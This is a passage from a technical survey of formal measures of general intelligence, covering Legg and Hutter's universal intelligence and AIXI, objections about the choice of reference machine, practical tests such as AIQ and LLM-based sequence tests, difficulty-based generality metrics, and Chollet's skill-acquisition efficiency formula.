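There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is a typical intelligence test question, which asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and gives 58 for k = 5. The expected answer is 10 because its rule is simpler. An agent in an unfamiliar environment must also choose between hypotheses that fit its observations, and giving simpler environments more weight rewards it, on average, for preferring simpler hypotheses.

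It will not succeed every time. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Every "yes" wins the note, except that the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A sensible player learns to keep saying "yes" and is killed, while a player who misses the pattern may survive. This lowers the sensible player's overall score only slightly, because the same game without the gun is simpler and so has more weight.

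Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works, not to solutions. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. By this definition, a complex environment can be easy. They imagine one with a rich and unpredictable structure that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Its description is long, but doing nothing is a perfect strategy.

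### A random agent, a chess computer and AIXI

A random agent gets a low score, though not zero, since some environments give reward whatever it does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but chess takes many bits to describe, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments.

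Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner. This learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, takes the action with the best record 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. They describe two simple environments in which it would fail. One gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, so the agent needs to remember what it just did. In the other, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for 16 times the resting reward, so it needs to look two steps ahead. Agents with these abilities should score higher, although Legg and Hutter argued for this ordering informally and did not calculate any scores.

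AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run, has the highest possible universal intelligence. At every step, it considers all computable environments, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It gets the highest score by construction, because the score uses the same simplicity weights.

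Legg and Hutter were unsure where people belong on the scale, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Comparing AIXI with a trained language model is also complicated. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's design and training method. A trained model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same data.

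### A definition that nobody can compute

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that they offered a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. No finite set of checks can rule out every regularity, but defining randomness as passing a particular set would be worse, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed every check.

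This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that any practical test has to replace K with something else. One candidate is Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length:

Kt = smallest value of (program length + log₂ of running time)

A program of 30 bits that runs for 1,024 steps gives a value of 40. Unlike K, Kt is computable, although the search for it can be very long.

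### The simplest environments dominate

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, objected that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. On those figures, an agent that was perfect in these 16 and useless everywhere else would score about 0.95, and so rank above an agent that scored 0.9 in every environment. They also noted that a genius who was poor at simple things would score badly.

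The 95% figure assumes a machine on which programs only a few bits long produce environments. On any machine, some finite set of environments carries 95% of the weight, but that set may be enormous. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the objection with a limit of 100 bits, arguing that almost all environments are more complex than that, yet the ones below the limit almost completely determine the score. But there could be up to about 2¹⁰⁰ environments below that limit, so the test could still be broad. The objection is serious only for machines on which very short programs produce environments.

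### A machine that favours chess

Any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most the translator's length. Legg and Hutter found this somewhat reassuring but acknowledged that changing the machine can reorder agents. Because K is an exponent in the formula, even a 20-bit translator allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of about a million.

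It is easy to invent a machine that makes a narrow agent look intelligent. Suppose that the one-bit program 0 produces chess against a fixed opponent, and that every other program is an ordinary one with a 1 in front. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and every other environment has half its previous weight. If the weight of chess was negligible before, an agent's new score is about

new score = (expected return at chess + old score) / 2

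Here are made-up figures for a chess program that always wins and a general learner that never does.

| Agent | Return at chess | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| General learner | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The chess program's score rises from a thirtieth of the learner's to more than three times the learner's. Deep Blue's low score therefore depends on using a machine on which chess takes many bits to describe.

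In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the problem is much worse. In one construction, nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight and AIXI, built for a different machine, chooses the action that leads to hell, AIXI scores less than 0.001. Any agent that starts with the other action scores more than 0.999.

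They also proved that every computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of machine. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a favoured policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. If the favoured policy is to do nothing and this environment has enough weight, doing nothing is nearly optimal.

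Legg and Hutter had suggested using only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That would exclude the chess machine, which has the rules of chess built in. But a machine's simplicity can only be measured relative to another machine. Leike and Hutter considered requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, and concluded that this only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find a natural machine, based on how easily machines can simulate one another, but this also failed.

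Dropping the weights and ranking agents by Pareto dominance, as XLand's designers did with percentiles, doesn't help. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, because for any agent, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. A ranking therefore needs weights, but badly chosen weights can produce almost any ranking. The proofs don't establish how much the ranking would change between machines that someone might reasonably pick.

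### Reward and Occam's razor

Another complaint is that the formula reduces intelligence to collecting reward and leaves out understanding, creativity and consciousness. Legg and Hutter reply that any such quality matters to them only if it affects performance in some environment, in which case the score already reflects it. They accept that a gigantic table of ready-made answers could score highly. Leike and Hutter proved a similar result for a version of the measure with discounted rewards. An agent that has memorised AIXI's first moves in every situation can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if it memorises enough of them.

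This is less of a problem for a measure of generality than for a measure of intelligence, since a table that worked in a huge range of environments would be general. But the measure leaves out how the agent acquired its abilities, which is the basis of Chollet's criticism of measuring performance alone.

In the formula, rewards come from the environment, whereas human pain and pleasure arise inside the person. Legg and Hutter concede that a separate goal system, outside both agent and environment, would be more accurate. They didn't want to put rewards under the agent's control, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward.

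Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging decisions across many environments but reject using Occam's razor to weight them. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they note that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. They accept simplicity as a guide for choosing algorithms because it can save computation or help a model generalise, but these benefits don't require the world to be simple. They also find the word "simplicity" vague.

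The charge of vagueness seems only partly right, because K is exact once someone has chosen a machine. Only the choice of machine is vague. The other objection is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter show that people expect intelligent agents to prefer simple explanations, which is a reason to include some tests of that preference, but not a reason to treat an environment as a thousand times less important because it is ten bits more complex.

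Legg and Hutter's weights do have to be unequal in some way, however, because under the "no free lunch" theorems, all algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. That would bring the measure closer to what most people want from a general agent, but someone would again have to choose the tasks.

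### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Instead of calculating K, they generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. If a program consists of random bits, every extra bit halves its chance of coming up, so simple environments appear more often without any explicit weighting. The estimate is just an average:

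AIQ = total reward over N sampled programs / N

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction that produces random values. In each cycle, the software gives a BF program the agent's recent actions and runs it. The program's first output becomes the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and its second becomes the observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle, since some would never have stopped. They also discarded programs that had no instruction for reading input or none for writing output.

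One extra bit in each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all the rewards. As a result, any agent that ignores its rewards has an expected AIQ of zero, because it loses as much on the reversed version of a program as it gains on the original. This includes a random agent, the agent that does nothing, and a chess program that plays the same way whether winning earns or loses points.

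Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. With 100,000 steps per program, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest.

| Agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | By the average reward of each action, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | By the learned value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Like Q(0), but also gives credit to earlier actions |
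| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | By simulating possible futures with a learned model, as an approximation of AIXI |

This was the order they expected. In shorter runs, every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its complex model took longer to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score, but giving its model a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8.

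Almost 40% of the usable environment programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more, and the researchers could not understand many of the 30-symbol ones. This spread is much wider than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's figure of 95% for 16 environments would suggest.

To test how much the choice of reference machine mattered, Legg and Veness varied the number of values a memory cell could hold, the size of the observations, the order of reward and observation, and the limit on computation. The results were qualitatively the same each time, but all these machines were variants of BF. Legg and Veness expected a machine resembling the language Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour logical rules, but they tried neither. They described their result as a single data point, encouraging mainly because BF was the first machine they tried.

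The test also included no specialist agents. Its agents were all general learners of increasing capability, so the sensible ranking doesn't show that AIQ would detect a narrow agent. A developer could, for example, store good strategies for the most common short programs and have the agent use its first few rewards to identify the program it was facing. Such an agent might score well on BF and be useless on another machine.

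### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could measure people, animals and machines on the same scale, however fast or slow they were. An examiner could stop the test at any time and get an estimate, and longer tests would give better estimates. The test is based on the same idea as Legg and Hutter's formula but adapts the complexity of the environments to the examinee. Complex environments count for more than in the original formula, and the test doesn't have to spend most of its time on trivial ones.

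In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a ball appears in one of three cells, and a chimpanzee gets a banana if it presses the matching button. No one has to explain the goal, since the chimpanzee can learn it from the rewards.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restricted the environments, because many simple programs produce the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't help measure its intelligence. They required that, at any point, at least two possible courses of action lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes the heaven and hell that Leike and Hutter later used in their proofs, although a biased machine could still give most of the weight to a single environment that meets this requirement. To make complexity computable, they replaced K with a variant of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time.

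The anYnt project developed these ideas between 2009 and 2011, and *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) compared people with Q-learning, the basic method behind Q(0). Legg and Veness reported that people did no better than the algorithm. The prototype's environments had only 3, 6 or 9 states, with random connections between them and a reward that moved along a fixed random path. Legg and Veness suspected that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

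This result is awkward for a test meant to be universal, because people are far more general than a small table of learned values by any ordinary standard. It counts against that set of environments more than against the formula, since the prototype was far from sampling all programs. But it shows that removing everything familiar to humans doesn't make a test neutral.

### Language models as the reference machine

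In 2026, Genewein and colleagues used universal intelligence to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. They say this use is "not literal" and give no scores for actual systems. They argue that intelligence has no sharp thresholds under such a measure, so the terms for its levels can stay informal.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revives the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. Test-takers give the next item in a sequence such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The new version replaces the original reference machine, a very simple computer, with a language model, and its programs are descriptions in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy".

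The complexity of a problem is again a form of Kt:

Kt = smallest value of (cost of the description in bits + log₂ of the number of tokens generated)

A token is a word or part of a word. The complexity of a description depends on the probability the model assigns it given the start of the sequence, and on how many tokens the model needs to work out the continuation. A probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, and 1,024 tokens add another 10. The test includes a sequence only if no other description of similar complexity fits the start and predicts a different continuation.

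A model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, was enough to estimate complexity for much stronger models. Across the twelve models tested, performance fell as Kt rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This approach makes the choice of reference machine deliberate. A language model assigns short descriptions to things that people often talk about, so the weights reflect human culture instead of the quirks of a small computer. This seems sensible for comparing language models, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure with no human bias. The test also covers only part of what they wanted to measure. They criticised the original C-test because the examinee only predicts a sequence and never has to explore or act, which is also true of the new test.

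## Separating generality from capability by task difficulty

Universal intelligence combines how well an agent performs and how many kinds of environment it can handle into a single number. A modest score could come from a weak agent that handles most simple tasks or from a stronger one with large gaps in what it can do. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) proposes two numbers instead. Capability is how far up a scale of difficulty an agent gets, and generality is how consistently it succeeds up to that point. An assistant that can do every simple task and no hard ones is therefore fully general but has low capability, while an agent that solves some very hard problems but fails trivial ones is not fully general.

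This approach doesn't require dividing tasks into domains. When generality is measured by counting mastered domains, the way tasks are divided can change the result. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each solve 15 of 24 problems, arranged in six groups of four. The first agent solves at least one problem in every group, while the second fails two groups completely, so the first looks broader. But when the same problems are sorted into four subject areas, the first agent fails everything in one area, including the easy problems. The second consistently solves easy problems and mostly fails hard ones.

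### Capability and spread

The calculation starts with an agent characteristic curve, which plots the agent's success rate ψ(h) against task difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, its capability is 5. Adding more easy tasks to the test would raise its average score but leave its capability at 5.

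Generality depends on the spread, which measures how far the curve departs from a sharp cut-off like this one:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Success on a harder task adds more to M, so if two agents have the same capability, the one with more of its successes on hard tasks has the larger spread. Here are four made-up agents, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10.

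| Agent | Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% up to 5, then 0% | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | 100% up to 4, 50% from 4 to 6, then 0% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0% up to 5, then 100% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For agent C, M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. Agents A and C would have the same average score on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty, but only A's results are predictable from task difficulty.

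For a smooth S-shaped curve, generality corresponds to how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did not use the slope itself because real curves are often too jagged for their slope to be meaningful. They also defined a normalised generality, which allows comparisons between tests with different difficulty scales. This measure is 1 for agent A, 0 for agent C and −1 for agent D.

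Generality means little without capability, because the formula gives infinite generality to an agent that fails every task and so has a spread of 0. The mix of tasks also still matters, as it does for an average. A test made up entirely of Go problems could give a high score to a program that only plays Go.

### People, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric mostly to existing test results. These are some of the averages for normalised generality.

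| Test | Test-takers | Basis of difficulty | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Kt complexity | 0.41 |
| Recognising objects | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 |
| Atari | 23 AI systems, one human reference | Comparison with the human | 0.88 |
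| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranks within the group | 0.74 |

In the maze test, about 13% of people had a negative score, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. In the letter series, two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most people. They solved some difficult series with such patterns but failed simple series of other kinds. People were the most capable and the most general at recognising objects, but that test covered only a small range of difficulties.

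The rats' success depended little on how many smells they had to remember. This is evidence against an assumption researchers often make when scoring this test, that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails.

The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and suggested that this link is weaker among more able people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested whether generality, by their own measures, similarly falls as capability rises. They found no clear sign of this, except in one analysis of programs that classify flowers.

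### Where difficulty comes from

In a comparison of 419 programs that sort irises into three species, the relationship between capability and generality depended on how difficulty was measured. When a flower's difficulty was the share of the ten most similar flowers that belonged to another species, more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). When it was the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, more capable programs tended to be slightly more general (0.11). The most general program also changed with the measure. Basing difficulty on a task's features therefore keeps other agents' results out of the calculation, but the tester must still choose which measure to use.

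Difficulty can also be based on people's failure rates, their ratings or the time they need. The research organisation METR uses time for software tasks, and Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that AI systems' success rates fall fairly smoothly as the time increases. But the tasks that are hard for people aren't always the ones that are hard for machines. *RIDE* (2025) found that human difficulty ratings for mathematics problems differed from language models' error rates. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is hard for most people and trivial for a calculator, so on a human-based scale a calculator would seem to solve hard problems while failing easy ones.

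Researchers can also estimate difficulty from the results of the agents being tested. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates question difficulty and language model ability together, much as Ho and colleagues did for whole benchmarks. This is convenient when there are no human results, but risky for measuring generality because the method itself can make agents look general.

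In the extreme case, a tester defines difficulty as the share of agents that fail a task but has only one agent. Every task the agent solves then has a difficulty of 0 and every task it fails has a difficulty of 1, so its curve is a perfect step no matter which tasks it solves.

Copies cause a similar problem in larger groups. Suppose nine copies of a chess program and one household robot attempt some chess problems and some chores, and each can do only its own kind of task. The chess problems count as easy because only 10% of attempts fail, and the chores count as hard because 90% fail. The chess program solves everything easy and nothing hard, so it is rated perfectly general, while the robot gets the lowest possible score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that basing difficulty on the tasks themselves avoids this problem.

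Their own data are consistent with some inflation. Normalised generality averages 0.52 over the six analyses that based difficulty on task features and 0.75 over the seven that based it on test results. The tasks and test-takers also differed, so the method may explain only part of the gap. The choice of models clearly mattered in *RIDE*, where difficulties estimated from 11 Qwen models alone correlated poorly with both human ratings and the error rates of the wider set of models.

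### When the best agent has the lowest generality

*Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 tasks for AI agents, sets four levels of difficulty by changing features such as grid size and the number of obstacles. The table gives each agent's success rate at each level. The 2021 formulas convert these rates into capability and spread, assuming each level covers one unit of difficulty.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert | Capability | Spread |
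|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.445 | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| PPO 2M | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 | 1.24 | 1.55 |
| SFT-250k | 0.647 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.303 | 1.79 | 1.68 |

SFT-250k does best at every difficulty level, yet it has the largest spread and therefore the lowest generality. Its successes on expert tasks lower its generality because it still fails about a third of the easy ones. Qwen3.5-4B does worst at every level and has the smallest spread, by a very small margin. SFT-250k also ranks last on normalised generality.

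This follows from the definition, but it makes generality a poor basis for ranking agents. Dhar and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that only generality, measured from the same kind of curve, makes evaluations comparable. Someone choosing between these four agents would want SFT-250k.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A single difficulty scale also doesn't show why a task is hard. One question may need specialist knowledge and another a long chain of reasoning, and an agent may be good at only one of these. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single scale with 18. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete.

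Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, nearly everyone can answer a level 1 question, and the share of people who can answer falls tenfold with each further level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters, who had discussed their larger disagreements.

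The team then tested 15 language models and drew a curve for each model on each scale. The natural science curve, for example, uses only questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. The area under a model's curve is its ability, which is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of those questions correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower its percentage correct to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

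Ability profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative reasoning ability is 4.5, while a typical GSM8K question demands about level 2 and hard OlymMATH questions often demand level 4 or 5 on some scales. A narrow model's profile would show high abilities on a few scales and low ones elsewhere, a pattern that a single generality score might not reveal.

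The team also trained a simple program to predict from the demand ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Its average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A fine-tuned language model given the questions themselves also reached 0.84 on familiar kinds but only 0.79 on new tasks.

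Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar kinds of question, and AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions.

The battery has few questions at level 5 or above. The best models tested answered many level 5 questions correctly, so their estimated abilities above 5 are extrapolations. The strongest of them, OpenAI's o1, is now old, and measuring current models would require harder questions.

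### Are the scales comparable?

An even profile shows breadth only if a level means about the same on every scale. Romero and colleagues checked the tenfold rule against human results from school and reasoning tests, using language models to estimate how the world's population would perform. Going up one level made success about 32 times rarer on the length scale, 17 times rarer on attention and 5 times rarer on knowledge, but made almost no difference on comprehension or spatial reasoning. A model with an ability of 4 on every scale would therefore be much further ahead of most people on some scales than on others.

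The exact factors are uncertain. In a check where the true answers were known, the language models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning tests but by 12 to 16 on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. On the scale for understanding other minds, higher levels came out as easier than lower ones, probably because they had few questions.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, applied a similar method to six AI systems, using 18 scales of their own and over 19,500 questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash separately rated the questions' demands on each scale. The team dropped two scales on which the two models' ratings barely correlated, and merged the other 16 into eight because many of those demands tended to rise and fall together.

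Using language models to rate the difficulty of questions for language models could be circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rating model only applies criteria written by people. That helps, but the rating model could still overestimate the difficulty of the kinds of question that language models tend to get wrong. This would make the tested models' curves steeper and their performance look more consistent than it is. Agreement with human raters, which Zhou and colleagues measured, is better protection against this bias.

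To predict success, a tester also has to decide whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a task demands level 2 in both language and planning, and an agent has abilities of 4 and 1, so it is 2 levels above one demand and 1 below the other. In a simplified version of Prunty and colleagues' model, averaging these differences gives a 62% chance of success, while using only the weaker ability gives 27%. Their formula can use either of these methods or a blend of the two, and they chose the setting by testing it on simulated agents with known abilities. In the six real systems they profiled, they found larger differences between abilities than between model families.

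## Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence does not account for how an agent acquired its skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a measure of intelligence should account for this, and defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. The paper also introduced ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test this efficiency.

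### Buying skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things the same way. Deep Blue played well because engineers wrote a chess program, so its skill is evidence of the engineers' general ability. The program itself could do nothing else, although many researchers in the 1970s had thought that chess required the full range of human reasoning.

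Training data can also take the place of general ability. Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each paired with a good action, and looks up the most similar one whenever it has to act. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike the stored ones.

After 45,000 years' worth of play, OpenAI Five beat top players at a restricted version of the team game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, weaker players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

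A high score on a task that developers know in advance can come from built-in knowledge or from practice. Chollet concluded that a test of intelligence must control for both and use tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. Measuring skill alone is still fine when the goal is only to build a program for one task, such as chess.

### The formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system. When a neural network learns a game, the training algorithm is the learning system and the finished network is the skill program.

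| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T | Task | A source of situations, such as chess positions, with a rule for scoring responses |
| θ | Skill threshold | The average test score that counts as solving the task |
| ω | Task value | How much the tester cares about solving the task |
| C | Curriculum | The situations, responses and feedback in one course of training |
| P | Priors | How much of the solution the system already has before training |
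| E | Experience | How much relevant new information the system receives in training |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty | How much of the solution is still missing, given the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training |

The intelligence of a system over a scope, which is a chosen set of tasks, is then

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ω × θ × sum over C of p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

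Here p(C) is the probability of curriculum C, and the sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold. A task that the system never learns therefore adds nothing, and a task that it learns half the time adds about half as much as it would if the system always learned it. A second version of the formula replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill that the system can reach.

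Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty with algorithmic information theory, which treats information as program length. H(a) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a, which Legg and Hutter write as K. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it can use b for free. If Sol is the shortest program that reaches the threshold in testing, TrainSol is the shortest one that does as well as possible in training, and S₀ is the system before training, then

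P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

GD = H(Sol | S₀, TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Suppose that Sol is 1,000 bits long. If a program that can use the untrained system needs only 800 bits to produce Sol, the system already has 200 of the 1,000 bits, and P is 0.2. If 400 bits are still missing when TrainSol is available too, GD is 0.4. (Chollet's text describes GD as the part of the solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the part that it leaves unexplained.)

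GD is above zero when the simplest rule that fits the training examples isn't good enough for the test. In Chollet's example, a program learns to label points on a line. The point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", so one of the simplest rules is that positive numbers are true. This rule mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A program that stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right, but it would be longer. Legg and Hutter's weights favour agents that prefer simple hypotheses, whereas Chollet's measure gives no credit for tasks on which the simplest rule is enough.

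Experience is a sum over the steps of training:

E = sum over steps t of [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, data at t)] / H(Sol)

where Sₜ is the system at step t. Each term is the amount that the new data could teach the system if it made perfect use of them. Noise counts for nothing, and neither does a lesson that the system has already absorbed. If a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in the first 10 of 100 lessons, the other 90 don't count as experience. A slow learner that needs all 100 is charged for all of them.

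### A simplified comparison

This made-up example simplifies the formula to one task and one curriculum with probability 1, and sets ω × θ to 1. Learners A and B start with the same priors and reach the same skill. Each lesson offers 0.03 of the solution. A absorbs all of it and needs 10 lessons, while B absorbs a tenth of it and needs 100. A third system is a program that engineers wrote for this task.

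| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Learner B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| Hand-built program | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill would give all three the same score. By Chollet's measure, A is more than six times as intelligent as B, and the hand-built program scores zero because it has nothing left to learn.

The formula therefore gives no credit for what a system can already do. An agent that started with every skill in the scope would score zero, although it would be the most general agent by almost every other metric. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and argues that performance and learning efficiency are separate quantities, not two estimates of the same one. Under a performance-based definition, evidence from 2024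 and 2025 supported the claim that AI had reached AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks, but the claim did not hold up under Chollet's definition.

Chollet defines a system's own scope as all the tasks of any value that it can learn to the threshold. If testers averaged each system's score over its own scope, they would not penalize a system for being narrow, so Chollet requires a fair comparison to use tasks that all the systems can learn. But this excludes tasks that only one of them can learn, which are much of what a measure of generality should detect.

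A fixed scope that includes tasks some systems can't learn would penalise narrowness, but the formula takes a mean, and the ratio for a single task has no upper limit. Suppose a specialist learns only one task in ten, with a GD of 0.8 and priors and experience totalling 0.08. Its ratio is 10 on that task and 0 on the others, for a mean of 1. If Learner A did as well on all ten tasks as in the example, it would average 0.8 and rank below the specialist. Capping each task's ratio or reporting low percentiles would help, as it does with Atari scores.

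### Objections to the formula

Like universal intelligence, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H. The computable approximation that Chollet hoped could guide research would therefore have no guaranteed margin of error.

The choice of programming language also matters more than Chollet's paper suggests. Changing the language alters H by at most a constant, but GD is a ratio, and adding the same constant to both parts of a ratio can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, the missing part of a solution is 1 bit out of 100, so GD is 0.01 and the task is rated trivial. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, GD for the same task becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, which rates it about as hard as possible.

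Gurevich accepts that a tester could fix one language with little built-in information. He also thinks the mathematics matters little to Chollet's approach and serves mainly as inspiration. That seems right, since Chollet's argument that enough prior knowledge or training data can produce skill without intelligence doesn't depend on any particular way of counting bits.

Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, and Valiant questioned what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet says in the paper that he means the definition to be useful for steering research, not to be the one true definition.

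Anyone applying the formula must also choose the scope, the thresholds and the task values, and Chollet calls the values subjective. A better curriculum raises a system's score, because the system reaches the threshold with less experience.

Priors are the hardest part to measure in current systems. A language model is trained on much of the internet before it is tested on a puzzle, and Chollet's framework counts all of that as priors. Only the part relevant to the puzzle matters, so training on a lot of French history hardly penalises a model on a geometry puzzle. But nobody knows how much of the solution to a given puzzle is already in the model's weights. Chollet thought it generally impractical to quantify priors fully and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

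### Core knowledge as a fair starting point

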